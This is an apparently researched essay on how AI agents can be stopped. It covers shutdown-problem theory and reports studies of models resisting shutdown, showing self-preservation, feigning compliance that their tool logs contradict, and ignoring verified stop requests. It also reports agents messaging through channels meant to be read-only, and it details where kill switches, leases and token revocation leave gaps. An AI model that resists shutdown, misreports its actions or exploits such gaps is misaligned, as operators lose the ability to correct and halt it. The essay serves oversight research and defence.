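*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines whether a system can learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by going outside to carry boxes in. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot then loses its outdoor reward, so it has more incentive to stay in and sort boxes, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

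Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if an agent that is repeatedly interrupted still learns to behave as if it would never be interrupted again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. It rates each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if an interruption forced a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions distort its ratings, but a small change fixes this.

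The proofs assume a correct reward function, a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and unlimited exploration. They also require a button that does not always work at first and approaches 100% reliability only over time, because constant interruption would keep the agent from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily have the same property, which matters because developers commonly train language models with such methods. Their scheme also builds the interruption into the agent as a forced change of behavior, so it assumes the forcing works.

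Thornley's three theorems are about agents that have already finished training. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. For an agent that simply maximizes expected value, the gain from prevention is

(*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*)

where *g* is the chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone, *f* is the lower chance if it interferes, *U* is the value of what follows if the button stays unpressed, and *P* is the value if someone presses it. If *U* is greater than *P*, the agent gains by preventing the press. If *P* is greater, it gains by causing one.

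The First Theorem extends this to many agents that do not maximize expected value. Its conditions look innocuous. For example, the agent's ranking of two prospects must not depend on what other options are available, and the agent must plan by predicting its own later choices. According to the Second Theorem, agents that discriminate well enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. If an agent is indifferent between shutdown and an ordinary day's work, it will prefer a slightly better day's work to shutdown. According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will make larger sacrifices.

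*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that the First Theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. One of the theorem's conditions requires the agent to treat dodging a shutdown order as neutral, which an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to do once a person has asked. This is a fair point about such agents, but it helps only if training has produced one. Thornley looked for a separate guarantee of shutdown because training might fail to produce such an agent.

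The formula also shows that an external stop can remove any gain from preventing a press. If nothing the agent can do changes the chance of a press, as was the case with MCAS, *f* equals *g* and the gain is zero, whatever the agent prefers.

### Two proposals for agents that accept shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose changing how an agent ranks its options. On an ordinary scale of value, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. If the penalty for evading a stop is 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 makes evasion the better choice. They therefore give the stop instruction lexical priority, meaning that the agent compares its options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. The ranking also depends on what the person has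 asked for, so the agent prefers shutting down when told to shut down and staying on when told to continue.

In theory, this meets Thornley's requirements. Benavoli and colleagues concede that such a preference would be hard to learn from data about human choices, the data developers usually use to teach preferences. Perez points to another of their conditions, that the surrounding systems can cope when the agent stops.

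*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the agent's main goal, with useful work as a fallback. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (isolated environments) with an off switch between them. Developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they could and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any system capable enough to worry them could escape the inner one, reach the switch and turn itself off. A less capable system could not reach the switch and would do the work instead. One way out of the inner sandbox might be a particular web page, which a system that gained open access to the internet could visit to shut down at once.

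Conitzer raises many of the objections himself. The system might find a destructive way to turn itself off, or first build other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Training might not instill the intended goal. People might come to depend on a system that later finds the switch and turns itself off. Developers might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and starting again, which Perez considers the central weakness. Unlike an operator's switch, the device responds to how capable the system is, so a weak system that was doing damage would keep running until somebody stopped it.

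### How often agents fail to stop

In constructed tests, models from several developers have interfered with their own shutdown. Perez cautions that many of these tests used stylized dilemmas, that the models often suspected they were being tested, and that nobody has measured how common this behavior is in real use.

Rates are lower in more ordinary settings. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios with no attacker, harmful request or malfunction. Another model judged whether each agent's reasoning or actions were risky. Perez cites a misaligned behavior rate of 15.8% where the motive was resisting shutdown, among the lowest for any motive, and 26.0% where it was minimizing effort. The 15.8% figure is probably too high for everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to bring out such motives, but it is still far too high for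 anyone to rely on cooperation alone.

Results also depend heavily on the model and on what the agent stands to lose. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by having a simulated person give agents decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept deletion or hand over to a replacement. The agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of episodes, including those where they only argued or stalled. The rate ranged from 4% for the best model to 64% for the worst. When a milder restriction replaced deletion, the share of episodes in which an agent blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the tool log showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed. Operators therefore need to check the log as well as the agent's reply.

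Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether agents comply with plain requests to stop in the middle of a task. They inserted the requests into records of software work, ran 63,000 tests on seven models, and let the agents check a digital signature to confirm who had sent each request. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded with real developers. Postponing the stop counted as a failure. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition, which allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later. A delayed shutdown would be little use to an operator trying to prevent imminent damage.

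Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working anyway. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after a successful signature check. The agents often gave the unfinished task as their reason, which fits Russell's coffee argument, but the stated reason may not be the real cause.

### Stop commands from impostors

An agent can also shut down too readily. In Shapira and colleagues' laboratory trial, a non-owner changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. It had identified him mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation. The cutout switches need no identity check because only people in the cockpit can reach them, but a message sent over a network could come from anyone.

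Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of error. In a separate set of tests they removed the signature check, so that requests arrived as ordinary text. They also planted false stop orders in files and query results that the agents read while working. These are the results for the second set of programming tasks:

| Model | Did not comply with a genuine request, signature check available | Did not comply with a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a planted order, no check |
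|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to verify requests, those that complied most readily with genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests but also failed to comply with 23% of the genuine ones. When it could verify requests, it complied with every genuine one. Some of the apparent resistance in the tests without verification may therefore be reasonable caution about an anonymous message.

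A digital signature lets a program verify who sent an order and that nobody has altered it. The operator signs the order with a secret key, and the program checks the signature with the matching public key. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, a control program checked the signature only when the model requested it, and the model then chose whether to stop. An operator could instead have the control program check every order and end the run itself, which would make the order an external stop rather than a request to the model. The check would matter even more in that setup, because a forged order would halt the agent without the model being able to question it.

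## Where a running AI deployment can be stopped

An external stop removes something an agent program needs to keep running. In most deployments, these things are in several places and belong to different companies. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model's output, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers and the power supply. Cutting off any one of them leaves some of the work running elsewhere, and how much depends on the deployment.

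### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The main agent checks stock levels and decides what to order. One sub-agent emails suppliers for quotes, and another places and pays for orders. Each of the three agents runs as a separate program on its own rented server, and all three call the same model with the hospital's API key. They exchange tasks and results through a message queue, a service that stores each message until the receiving program collects it.

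The ordering sub-agent holds a payment credential that lets it charge the hospital's card. The main agent has set up a scheduled job, a short program that a cloud service starts at 2 a.m. every night to reorder items on a fixed list. The job never calls the model. It pays with its own token, which the payment service issued on the authority of the original credential.

One day a broken scanner in the storeroom starts reporting that the hospital has no examination gloves, and it still does so after deliveries arrive. The main agent keeps ordering gloves and adding them to the nightly list. By the time a manager notices, the hospital has paid for several large orders. Another is waiting to ship, and its supplier has placed a hold on the hospital's card and will charge it when the order ships. A payment for yet another order has just failed, and the ordering sub-agent's program is retrying it.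 No other tool call is under way.

### Seven places to cut

The model company controls the model's output and can refuse requests from a single customer. The hospital can get the same result by revoking its own API key. Either way, none of the three agents can produce a next step. But their programs still carry out tool calls they have already received, so the retried payment may go through.

Whoever deployed the agent usually controls its interfaces to tools. Here that is the hospital, which could revoke the payment credential. But Perez warns that a program may respond to a blocked tool by retrying, substituting another tool or taking another route. The ordering sub-agent, for example, might ask a supplier to send an invoice instead. Zhu and Wang (2026) also point out, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, that revoking a token establishes only that its issuer no longer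 accepts it. Other tokens derived from it may still work, and operations that a service has already accepted may still go through. The nightly job can therefore still pay, and the supplier can still collect on its hold.

Some commercial products intervene at this point. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need. It presumably can't block credentials it doesn't manage, which might include the nightly job's token.

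The hospital or its cloud company can shut down the server that runs an agent program. If either shuts down the main agent's server, the main agent stops, unless control software starts a replacement on another machine. The sub-agents keep working because they run on other servers.

The model company, or a cloud company acting for it, can also shut down the model's servers. For the hospital this has the same effect as losing its API key, but every other user of the model loses service too. A company may have to cut off every user if it can't separate the ones it needs to stop from the rest, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

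Perez assigns control of the processors to chip makers and regulators, but notes that existing export controls cover who acquires chips, not how the chips run afterwards. A data center's operator can disconnect the chips in it. If the operator disconnects the chips that served a hospital's last request, another copy of the model answers the next request. Switches built into the chips are still mostly proposals.

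A data center or electricity company can cut the power. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". Vermeer thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. In the hospital's case, cutting power to the building that houses the main agent's server would stop the main agent and every other customer's programs there. It could also corrupt the logs of what the agent had done.

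In a footnote, Perez adds a seventh place, the channel through which agents communicate. If the hospital shut down its message queue, the main agent could no longer hand out tasks, and the sub-agents would stop after finishing their current ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read.

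Closing the official channel may not be enough, because agents can also influence each other through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

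The table shows how each cut would affect the purchasing system if the hospital or another owner made only that cut. In every case, the supplier would still collect payment for the order awaiting shipment.

| Cut | Main agent | Sub-agents | Retried payment | Nightly job | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output for the hospital | Stalls | Stall | May go through | Runs | Other hospital programs that use the same key |
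| Payment credential | Runs | Run, but cannot charge the card | Fails | Runs and pays | Anyone who shares the credential |
| Main agent's server | Stops unless restarted | Run | May go through | Runs | Other programs on the server |
| All the model's servers | Stalls | Stall | May go through | Runs | Every user of the model |
| Some of the model's processors | Runs | Run | May go through | Runs | Nobody, if other copies have room |
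| Power to the main agent's building | Stops unless restarted elsewhere | Run | May go through | Runs | Every customer in the building |
| Message queue | Runs, but cannot delegate | Finish current tasks | May go through | Runs | Other programs that use the queue |

### Why sub-agents outlive the agent that started them

In a deployment like the hospital's, sub-agents are separate programs from the main agent. The main agent, or parent, starts a sub-agent through a platform, sends it a task and waits for the result. After that, the sub-agent needs the parent only for its next task. If the hospital stops the parent, the ordering sub-agent can still pay for the gloves and send its report to a queue that nobody reads.

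Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to every sub-agent it started. An agent that has crashed or lost power can't pass the signal on, so they also recommend limiting how long a sub-agent can run, how many can run at once and how many requests they can make. A time limit eventually stops a sub-agent even if no signal reaches it.

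A similar problem arises inside a single agent program. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agent programs. In one test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was still working. In all six frameworks, at least one common kind of tool completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. The program had stopped waiting for the tool, but the tool was running separately and the cancellation did not stop it.

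Approval steps failed in a similar way. Five of the frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five, another action started in the same step went ahead during the pause, before the person could refuse. Khan ran these tests on minimal programs without a model, so they show what the frameworks allow, not how often these failures occur in use. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks and gave them tasks that could trigger the approval fault, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs.

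*Airlock* (2026) reviews the frameworks' built-in stop controls and finds the same gap between agents. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, for example, an operator can cancel a group of cooperating agents, but agents that have already received messages will continue.

Revoking permissions could remove access from orphaned sub-agents without anyone having to find them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. At the hospital, this would disable the nightly job's token along with the original payment credential.

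Revoking everything below the purchasing agent could also stop work that should continue. If the quotes sub-agent also works for the hospital's pharmacy, which authorized it separately, the pharmacy would be cut off too. *VERA* (2026) therefore argues that a revocation should name the particular link it withdraws and spare any agent that still has valid authority from someone else. It should still reach agents that have lost all their authority, even when another company runs them. This standard is sensible, but it requires the hospital and every company involved to keep accurate records of who authorized what.

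### The smallest combination that stops everything

The hospital needs four actions to stop the purchasing system completely:

- Revoke its API key for the model, which stalls all three agents and any replacement copies.
- Revoke the payment credential, which blocks the payment that the ordering sub-agent's program is retrying.
- Delete the nightly job and its token.
- Have the supplier cancel the waiting order and release the hold before the gloves ship.

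If the hospital leaves out any one of these actions, the system can still buy gloves. The hospital can take the first three itself, but the last needs the supplier's cooperation. The law is of little help with such combinations. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez found none that provides for a halt in several places at once, and none in force that covers a deployment's servers, processors or power supply.

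The hospital is also fortunate that all three agents depend on one API key. It would have to make more cuts if the sub-agents used models from different companies, or if their programs switched to a second model when the first did not respond.

Operators can conclude too early that a system has stopped. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the local program exit, but a message already in another company's queue then turns a reservation into a completed transaction. They propose reporting one of three results: nothing started under the old authority can still take effect, something can, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. Under this scheme a timeout never counts as success, so if the supplier doesn't reply, the hospital has to treat the order as still live.

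A broader cut would need fewer steps. The hospital's bank could block the card, which would stop both the retried payment and the nightly purchases, but then every other department that uses the card could not pay. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) discuss this trade-off in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Like Perez, they divide the places to intervene into levels, from physical infrastructure to software and communications, and note that whoever can act at a level may not be the system's developer.

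Each level of a deployment can be cut narrowly or broadly. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and block one network address or the connections between many. A company might stop a malicious customer by restricting that customer's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad cuts at once.

Ji and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive combination of cuts that will halt the incident. To find it, responders need to know where the activity comes from, who controls each cut, how to contact them and how to verify the result. Narrow cuts therefore depend on knowing the deployment well. If the hospital's staff have forgotten about the nightly job, their narrow cuts will fail when it runs at 2 a.m., but blocking the card would still prevent the purchase. A broad cut can be justified despite the disruption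 when staff are unsure what is running.

### What no cut reverses

All four actions leave the hospital with gloves it has already paid for. Messages sent, payments made and records changed remain as they are wherever the cut is made, and Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of stopping. Khan uses "commit point" to mean the moment after which a tool can no longer take back an action by itself, such as when a payment request captures the money. A cut before that point can prevent the action, but afterward people have to repair the damage, usually with help from someone outside the deployment.

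Some effects are easier to repair than others. A supplier may accept returns and refund the hospital. Staff can correct the stock records from a backup if the agents couldn't also change the backup. They can also send a correction after an unwanted request for quotes, but by then a supplier may have turned away another customer to reserve the stock.

Restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't repair these effects and can add to them. Many frameworks save an agent's progress so that it can return to an earlier step. According to *Airlock*, going back in LangGraph, a widely used framework, runs every later step again. If the hospital restored its purchasing agent to that morning's state, the agent could order the gloves again. Khan found a related fault in LangGraph when a step took an action and then paused for approval. Resuming the run restarted the step and repeated the action. Three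 of the other frameworks Khan tested kept a record of completed work, so they didn't repeat actions when resumed.

Perez proposes delaying the commit point for selected actions so that someone has time to intervene. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail system could wait before releasing a message. Because delays have drawbacks, Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous. In the case of the glove order awaiting shipment, the hospital can still cancel without asking for a refund because the supplier collects payment only when it ships.

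### Why the order of the cuts matters

Operators of chemical plants have long had to shut systems down in a particular order, because a running plant holds heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and cutting the power abruptly can release them. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between removing power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. The 737's cutout switches remove power at once. Perez argues that an agent needs something closer to a controlled stop, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent.

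A controlled stop of the purchasing system would begin by blocking new actions, so that the agents could not refill the queue while staff were emptying it. The block is most reliable at the service that receives the action. In small test runs by Zhu and Wang, an already scheduled action still took effect when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority. The action did not take effect when the receiving service also rejected anything that relied on the old authority. Khan built a gate on a similar principle, which every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the failures in the framework tests and added about a thousandth of a second to each write, but it works only if no action can bypass it.

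Staff would next cancel the nightly job, the order awaiting shipment and any queued messages. They may need the agents' accounts to do this. If the hospital has closed its supplier account to block new orders, staff can't use it to cancel the existing order and will have to telephone the supplier. The hospital can avoid this problem by giving staff a separate login or by blocking purchases while still allowing cancellations.

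Before deleting anything or cutting the power, staff should copy the logs to a place the agents can't change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating a faulty system and recording where its data came from before deleting any of it, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. Staff can also check the logs immediately for jobs or tokens that nobody remembered. After Lion Air 043, a 737 MAX flight, the captain didn't record the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cutout switches in the aircraft's log, and the next crew took off with the same fault.

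The hospital should wait until then to shut down the servers and remove the records that would restart the programs. It should also remove the agents' identities unless it intends to use them again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking an agent's session can leave its registration and trusted connections in place, where someone could misuse them later.

Sometimes there isn't time for this sequence. TechTarget, a technology publication, distinguishes a session quarantine, which suspends the faulty task so that staff can resume it later, from a hard stop, which immediately cuts network connections, ends running programs and revokes credentials. Quarantine is suitable for an agent that orders unwanted gloves. If an agent were sending patients' records to strangers, the hospital should cut its network connection at once and accept that the logs might be incomplete.

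### What would count as a safe state

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". Perez notes that the Act doesn't define the term, and that no other instrument in the survey specifies the order of a shutdown. In a chemical plant, engineers can define a safe state by physical conditions, such as which valves are closed, and build an automatic system that brings the plant to that state. An agent has no equivalent resting state, because much of what matters is in other organizations' systems.

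It would be reasonable to consider the purchasing system safely stopped when no agent, job or token can start another purchase, and every order already begun is complete, cancelled or assigned to a member of staff. The stock records should match what is on the shelves, and the agents should have no access to the logs. The hospital must also still be able to buy supplies, because running out of medicine would put patients at risk. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum level of essential service when an AI system stops.

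On Ethiopian 302, the cutout switches stopped the trim motor but left the aircraft unsafe, because the pilots then needed that motor to correct the trim. The operator of an AI agent can have a similar problem after closing the accounts needed for repairs.

The hospital has more time than the pilots did, since surplus gloves can sit in a storeroom for weeks. Other systems may allow less time. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

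The pilots could read the remaining trim error from a single scale beside the trim wheel, but the hospital has to work out what is still wrong from its logs, bank records and suppliers. Its scanner is still broken. If staff restore the agents' access before repairing it, the orders will start again, as the nose-down trim did when both 737 crews switched the motor back on.

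## Stopping every copy: orders to stop and permissions that expire

The hospital could stop its purchasing system with four actions, partly because all three of its agents used one API key. Another operator might have 1,200 copies of an agent in several data centers. It can order every copy to stop, or it can give every copy a permission that expires unless renewed, and then stop renewing it.

### Sending an order to every copy

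Suppose each copy stops with probability *p* when the operator sends the order, and that the copies succeed or fail independently. The chance that all *n* copies stop is *pⁿ*. If the order works 99.9% of the time on each copy, then for 1,200 copies

0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

If an order to stop has a 0.001 chance of failing on each of 1,200 copies, the expected number of copies still running is 1,200 × 0.001 = 1.2. At least one copy keeps running in about 70% of attempts. To stop every copy 99% of the time, the order could fail on any given copy only about once in 120,000 attempts.

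If the failures were random, like lost messages, sending the order a second time reduces the expected number of copies still running to 0.0012.

Many failures have a shared cause, though. Suppose the copies run in twelve clusters of 100, and each cluster's control software passes the order to all of its copies or, one time in a thousand, to none. The expected number of copies left running is still 1.2, but now every copy stops in 98.8% of attempts, and in the rest at least 100 keep running. A second order won't reach them if the control software is still broken.

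A fault in the stop mechanism can affect every copy at once. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) stores the stop order as a flag outside the agent, and the agent program checks the flag before each action. The post recommends controls that fail closed, meaning the agent stops if the control breaks. But in the first sample program, the agent continues if the flag is missing, so if something erased the flag, no copy would stop.

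A flag still has an advantage over a message sent once, because a new copy would read the flag before its first action. Control software that replaces stopped copies may start new ones after the message is sent, and those copies never receive it.

### Why a silent copy may still be running

Suppose 1,150 copies confirm that they have stopped and 50 do not reply. Some of the 50 may have crashed, or stopped before they could confirm. Others may be running on machines that the operator can't reach but that can still reach a payment service.

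Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) deals with networks that have no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation can take. In such a network, no program can reliably determine whether another has crashed or is only "very slow". Real networks are usually fast, but an operator rarely has a guaranteed limit on these delays.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that each program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If a monitor receives no heartbeat from a program within a set time, it adds the program to a list of suspected crashes. If a heartbeat arrives later, the monitor removes the program from the list and allows it more time in future. Chandra and Toueg judge such monitors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the monitor eventually suspects every program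 that has crashed. A monitor that suspected every program would be complete but useless, so accuracy limits how often the monitor suspects a program that is running.

The harm from a false suspicion depends on what the monitor is for. A service that mistakes a slow copy for a crashed one and replaces it runs an extra copy for a while, but an operator who makes that mistake during a shutdown counts a running copy as stopped. Waiting longer before suspecting a copy makes the mistake less likely but can't rule it out. Chandra and Toueg also assume that a crashed program stays crashed, which isn't true where control software restarts it.

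The paper contrasts its approach with that of Isis, a system that removed any program it suspected of having crashed from every group the program belonged to, even if the program was still running. Each false alarm therefore removed a working program, so Isis had to wait longer before suspecting one. False alarms don't do this harm in a shutdown, because the operator wants every program removed. The operator doesn't have to find out whether a silent copy is running if the services it depends on will no longer accept its requests.

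### How a lease works

A lease achieves this with a time limit. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, defined it as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over a thing until a set time. They designed it for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. Until the lease expires, the workstation can use its local copy without contacting the server, because the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval. If someone tries to install a new version while the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change.

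The server never determines whether the workstation crashed or lost its connection, and doesn't need to. Gray and Cheriton describe the general principle as the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

For a deployment of AI agents, the steps would be:

1. **Issue.** When an agent program starts, an issuer gives it a credential with an expiry time. The issuer signs the credential so that nobody can alter the time.
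2. **Renew.** Around the time the credential expires, the program requests another. The issuer checks whether the agent may still run.
3. **Refuse.** To stop the agents, the operator sets the issuer to reject their requests. It must refuse new leases as well as renewals, or a restarted copy could get a fresh one.
4. **Lapse.** Each lease expires, and the services that check leases reject the agent's requests.

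Many companies already have most of what they need to issue permissions that expire. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives programs access tokens, which are temporary credentials for using email, files and other services. By default, each token lasts for a random period of between 60 and 90 minutes, so that programs don't all request new ones at once. A service that receives a token checks its signature and expiry time without contacting Entra. Microsoft says Entra reapplies a company's access policies each time an agent requests a token. In February 2026 Microsoft added a way to deactivate an application. A deactivated application can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire.

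Renewal protects against a faulty agent only if the issuer checks more than whether the agent is running. Hemingway retells an account of a four-agent research system in which two agents sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days. The system passed every health check, and nobody noticed the loop until someone opened an invoice for $47,000. An issuer that renewed the lease of any healthy agent would have kept renewing these. A spending limit, or a rule that a person must approve every tenth renewal, could have stopped them.

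### How long a copy can keep acting

The longest overrun occurs when the issuer renews a copy's lease just before the operator's refusal takes effect. The copy then has a full lease of length *L*. If the service's clock is behind the issuer's by up to *ε*, the service may accept requests for that much longer. An action it accepts at the last moment may take up to a further time *d* to complete. The longest overrun is therefore

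*T* = *L* + *ε* + *d*

Clock errors in the other direction only make a lease end early. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry in their file system, where a fast server clock or a slow workstation clock could cause errors, but a slow server clock or a fast workstation clock only produced extra messages. They assumed that the clocks agreed to within a small fraction of the lease's length. The term *d* can be far larger than the others. In the hospital example, the supplier would have charged the card when the gloves shipped, perhaps days later.

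If 1,200 agents each act every 10 seconds, together they take 7,200 actions a minute. The table shows the results for three lease lengths, leaving out *ε* and *d*. The averages and the last column assume that renewals are spread evenly over time and that each agent renews only when its lease expires.

| Lease length | Most further actions | Average further actions | Renewals per second | Agents halted by a 30-minute issuer outage |
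|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 36,000 | 18,000 | 4 | All |
| 60 minutes | 432,000 | 216,000 | 0.33 | Half |
| 28 hours | 12.1 million | 6 million | 0.01 | About 2% |

These counts start when the issuer begins refusing, which may be some time after the operator decides to stop. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to reach every system and may take seven minutes or longer. Microsoft warns that changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, and recommends revoking a user's sessions directly when the change is urgent.

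People also need time to respond. Axios reports that after an automated monitor raises an alarm about an agent, OpenAI's staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Like a lease, the rule makes stopping the default. But in 30 minutes the 1,200 agents could take 216,000 actions, six times as many as they could take before a five-minute lease expired.

The 1,200 agents make only four renewals a second, which is a trivial load. A company that issues tokens to millions of programs has to handle far more renewals, and every program has to cope when one is late. Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes across its services and found that this made the services less reliable "without eliminating risks". Gray and Cheriton found that even a ten-second lease cut the traffic from checking files by 90%, compared with checking at every use, and that longer leases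 gained little more. But their workstations were on a fast local network with one server, so the figure doesn't apply to agents that use services around the world.

### Revoking a permission before it expires

An operator can also try to end a permission early, but a service that checks tokens by itself does not receive updates from the issuer. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, if an administrator disables an account and revokes its sessions, the account can't get new tokens, but a token it already holds may keep working for up to 90 minutes.

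A service could instead ask the issuer about a token every time it receives one. A published standard describes how to do this, but Entra doesn't support it because, Microsoft says, an extra exchange for every request would be too expensive. Entra instead notifies services when certain events occur, such as an administrator disabling an account or revoking its sessions. The services then reject the account's tokens before they expire. Microsoft, which calls this continuous access evaluation, aims for a nearly immediate effect but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

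ERNW measured the delays at the four services that Microsoft's main documentation lists. SharePoint and Teams usually began rejecting tokens within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph, a common interface to many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, so these figures are rough. Only rules about network location took effect instantly in every test. The services already hold those rules, so they can apply them to each request without waiting for a notice.

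Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services that ERNW could check, only 33 supported early revocation. ERNW found no sign of it in Azure Storage or in Azure Key Vault, which holds passwords and keys. Other companies have no public way to add early revocation to their own services.

Support is narrower still for accounts that belong to software. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that it covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages for programs running there. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) says that an administrator can revoke a software account's access early by marking the account as compromised, but only if its tokens show that the program supports this.

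The program has to request that marker. ERNW found that even Microsoft's own programs regularly requested ordinary tokens from services that supported early revocation. An attacker with a stolen renewal credential could deliberately request ordinary tokens too. In the case of an AI agent, the program that the operator may need to stop therefore controls part of the interrupt.

Token lifetimes and revocation rules differ widely between providers. The Google figures below come from Google Cloud's *Token types*, and the figures for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, come from its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. The 24-hour figure comes from Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*.

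| Credential | Lifetime | Revocation before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ordinary access token | 60 to 90 minutes by default | Generally not possible |
| Microsoft, token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 28 hours | Usually within minutes, for listed events |
| Microsoft, managed identity token | Cached for about 24 hours | No way to force an early refresh |
| Google Cloud, service account access token | 5 minutes to 12 hours | Not possible |
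| AWS, temporary credential | Until its set expiry time | Not possible, but administrators can remove its permissions |

Microsoft allows the 28-hour lifetime because it expects to end access by revoking tokens rather than waiting for them to expire. The longer lifetime makes applications more stable, but it makes expiry a weaker fallback. If a revocation notice fails to arrive, or the event isn't on Microsoft's list, the 1,200 agents could take about 12 million actions before their tokens expired. ERNW found the extended lifetime at only seven of the 33 services. An operator would do better to combine early revocation with a short lease, so that agents keep access for minutes rather than a day if a notice is missed.

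Revocation can also be too broad. Until August 2026, an emergency revocation on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, cancelled all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes how administrators can now revoke one type, such as the tokens of connected applications, and leave the others working.

### Rejecting outdated permissions

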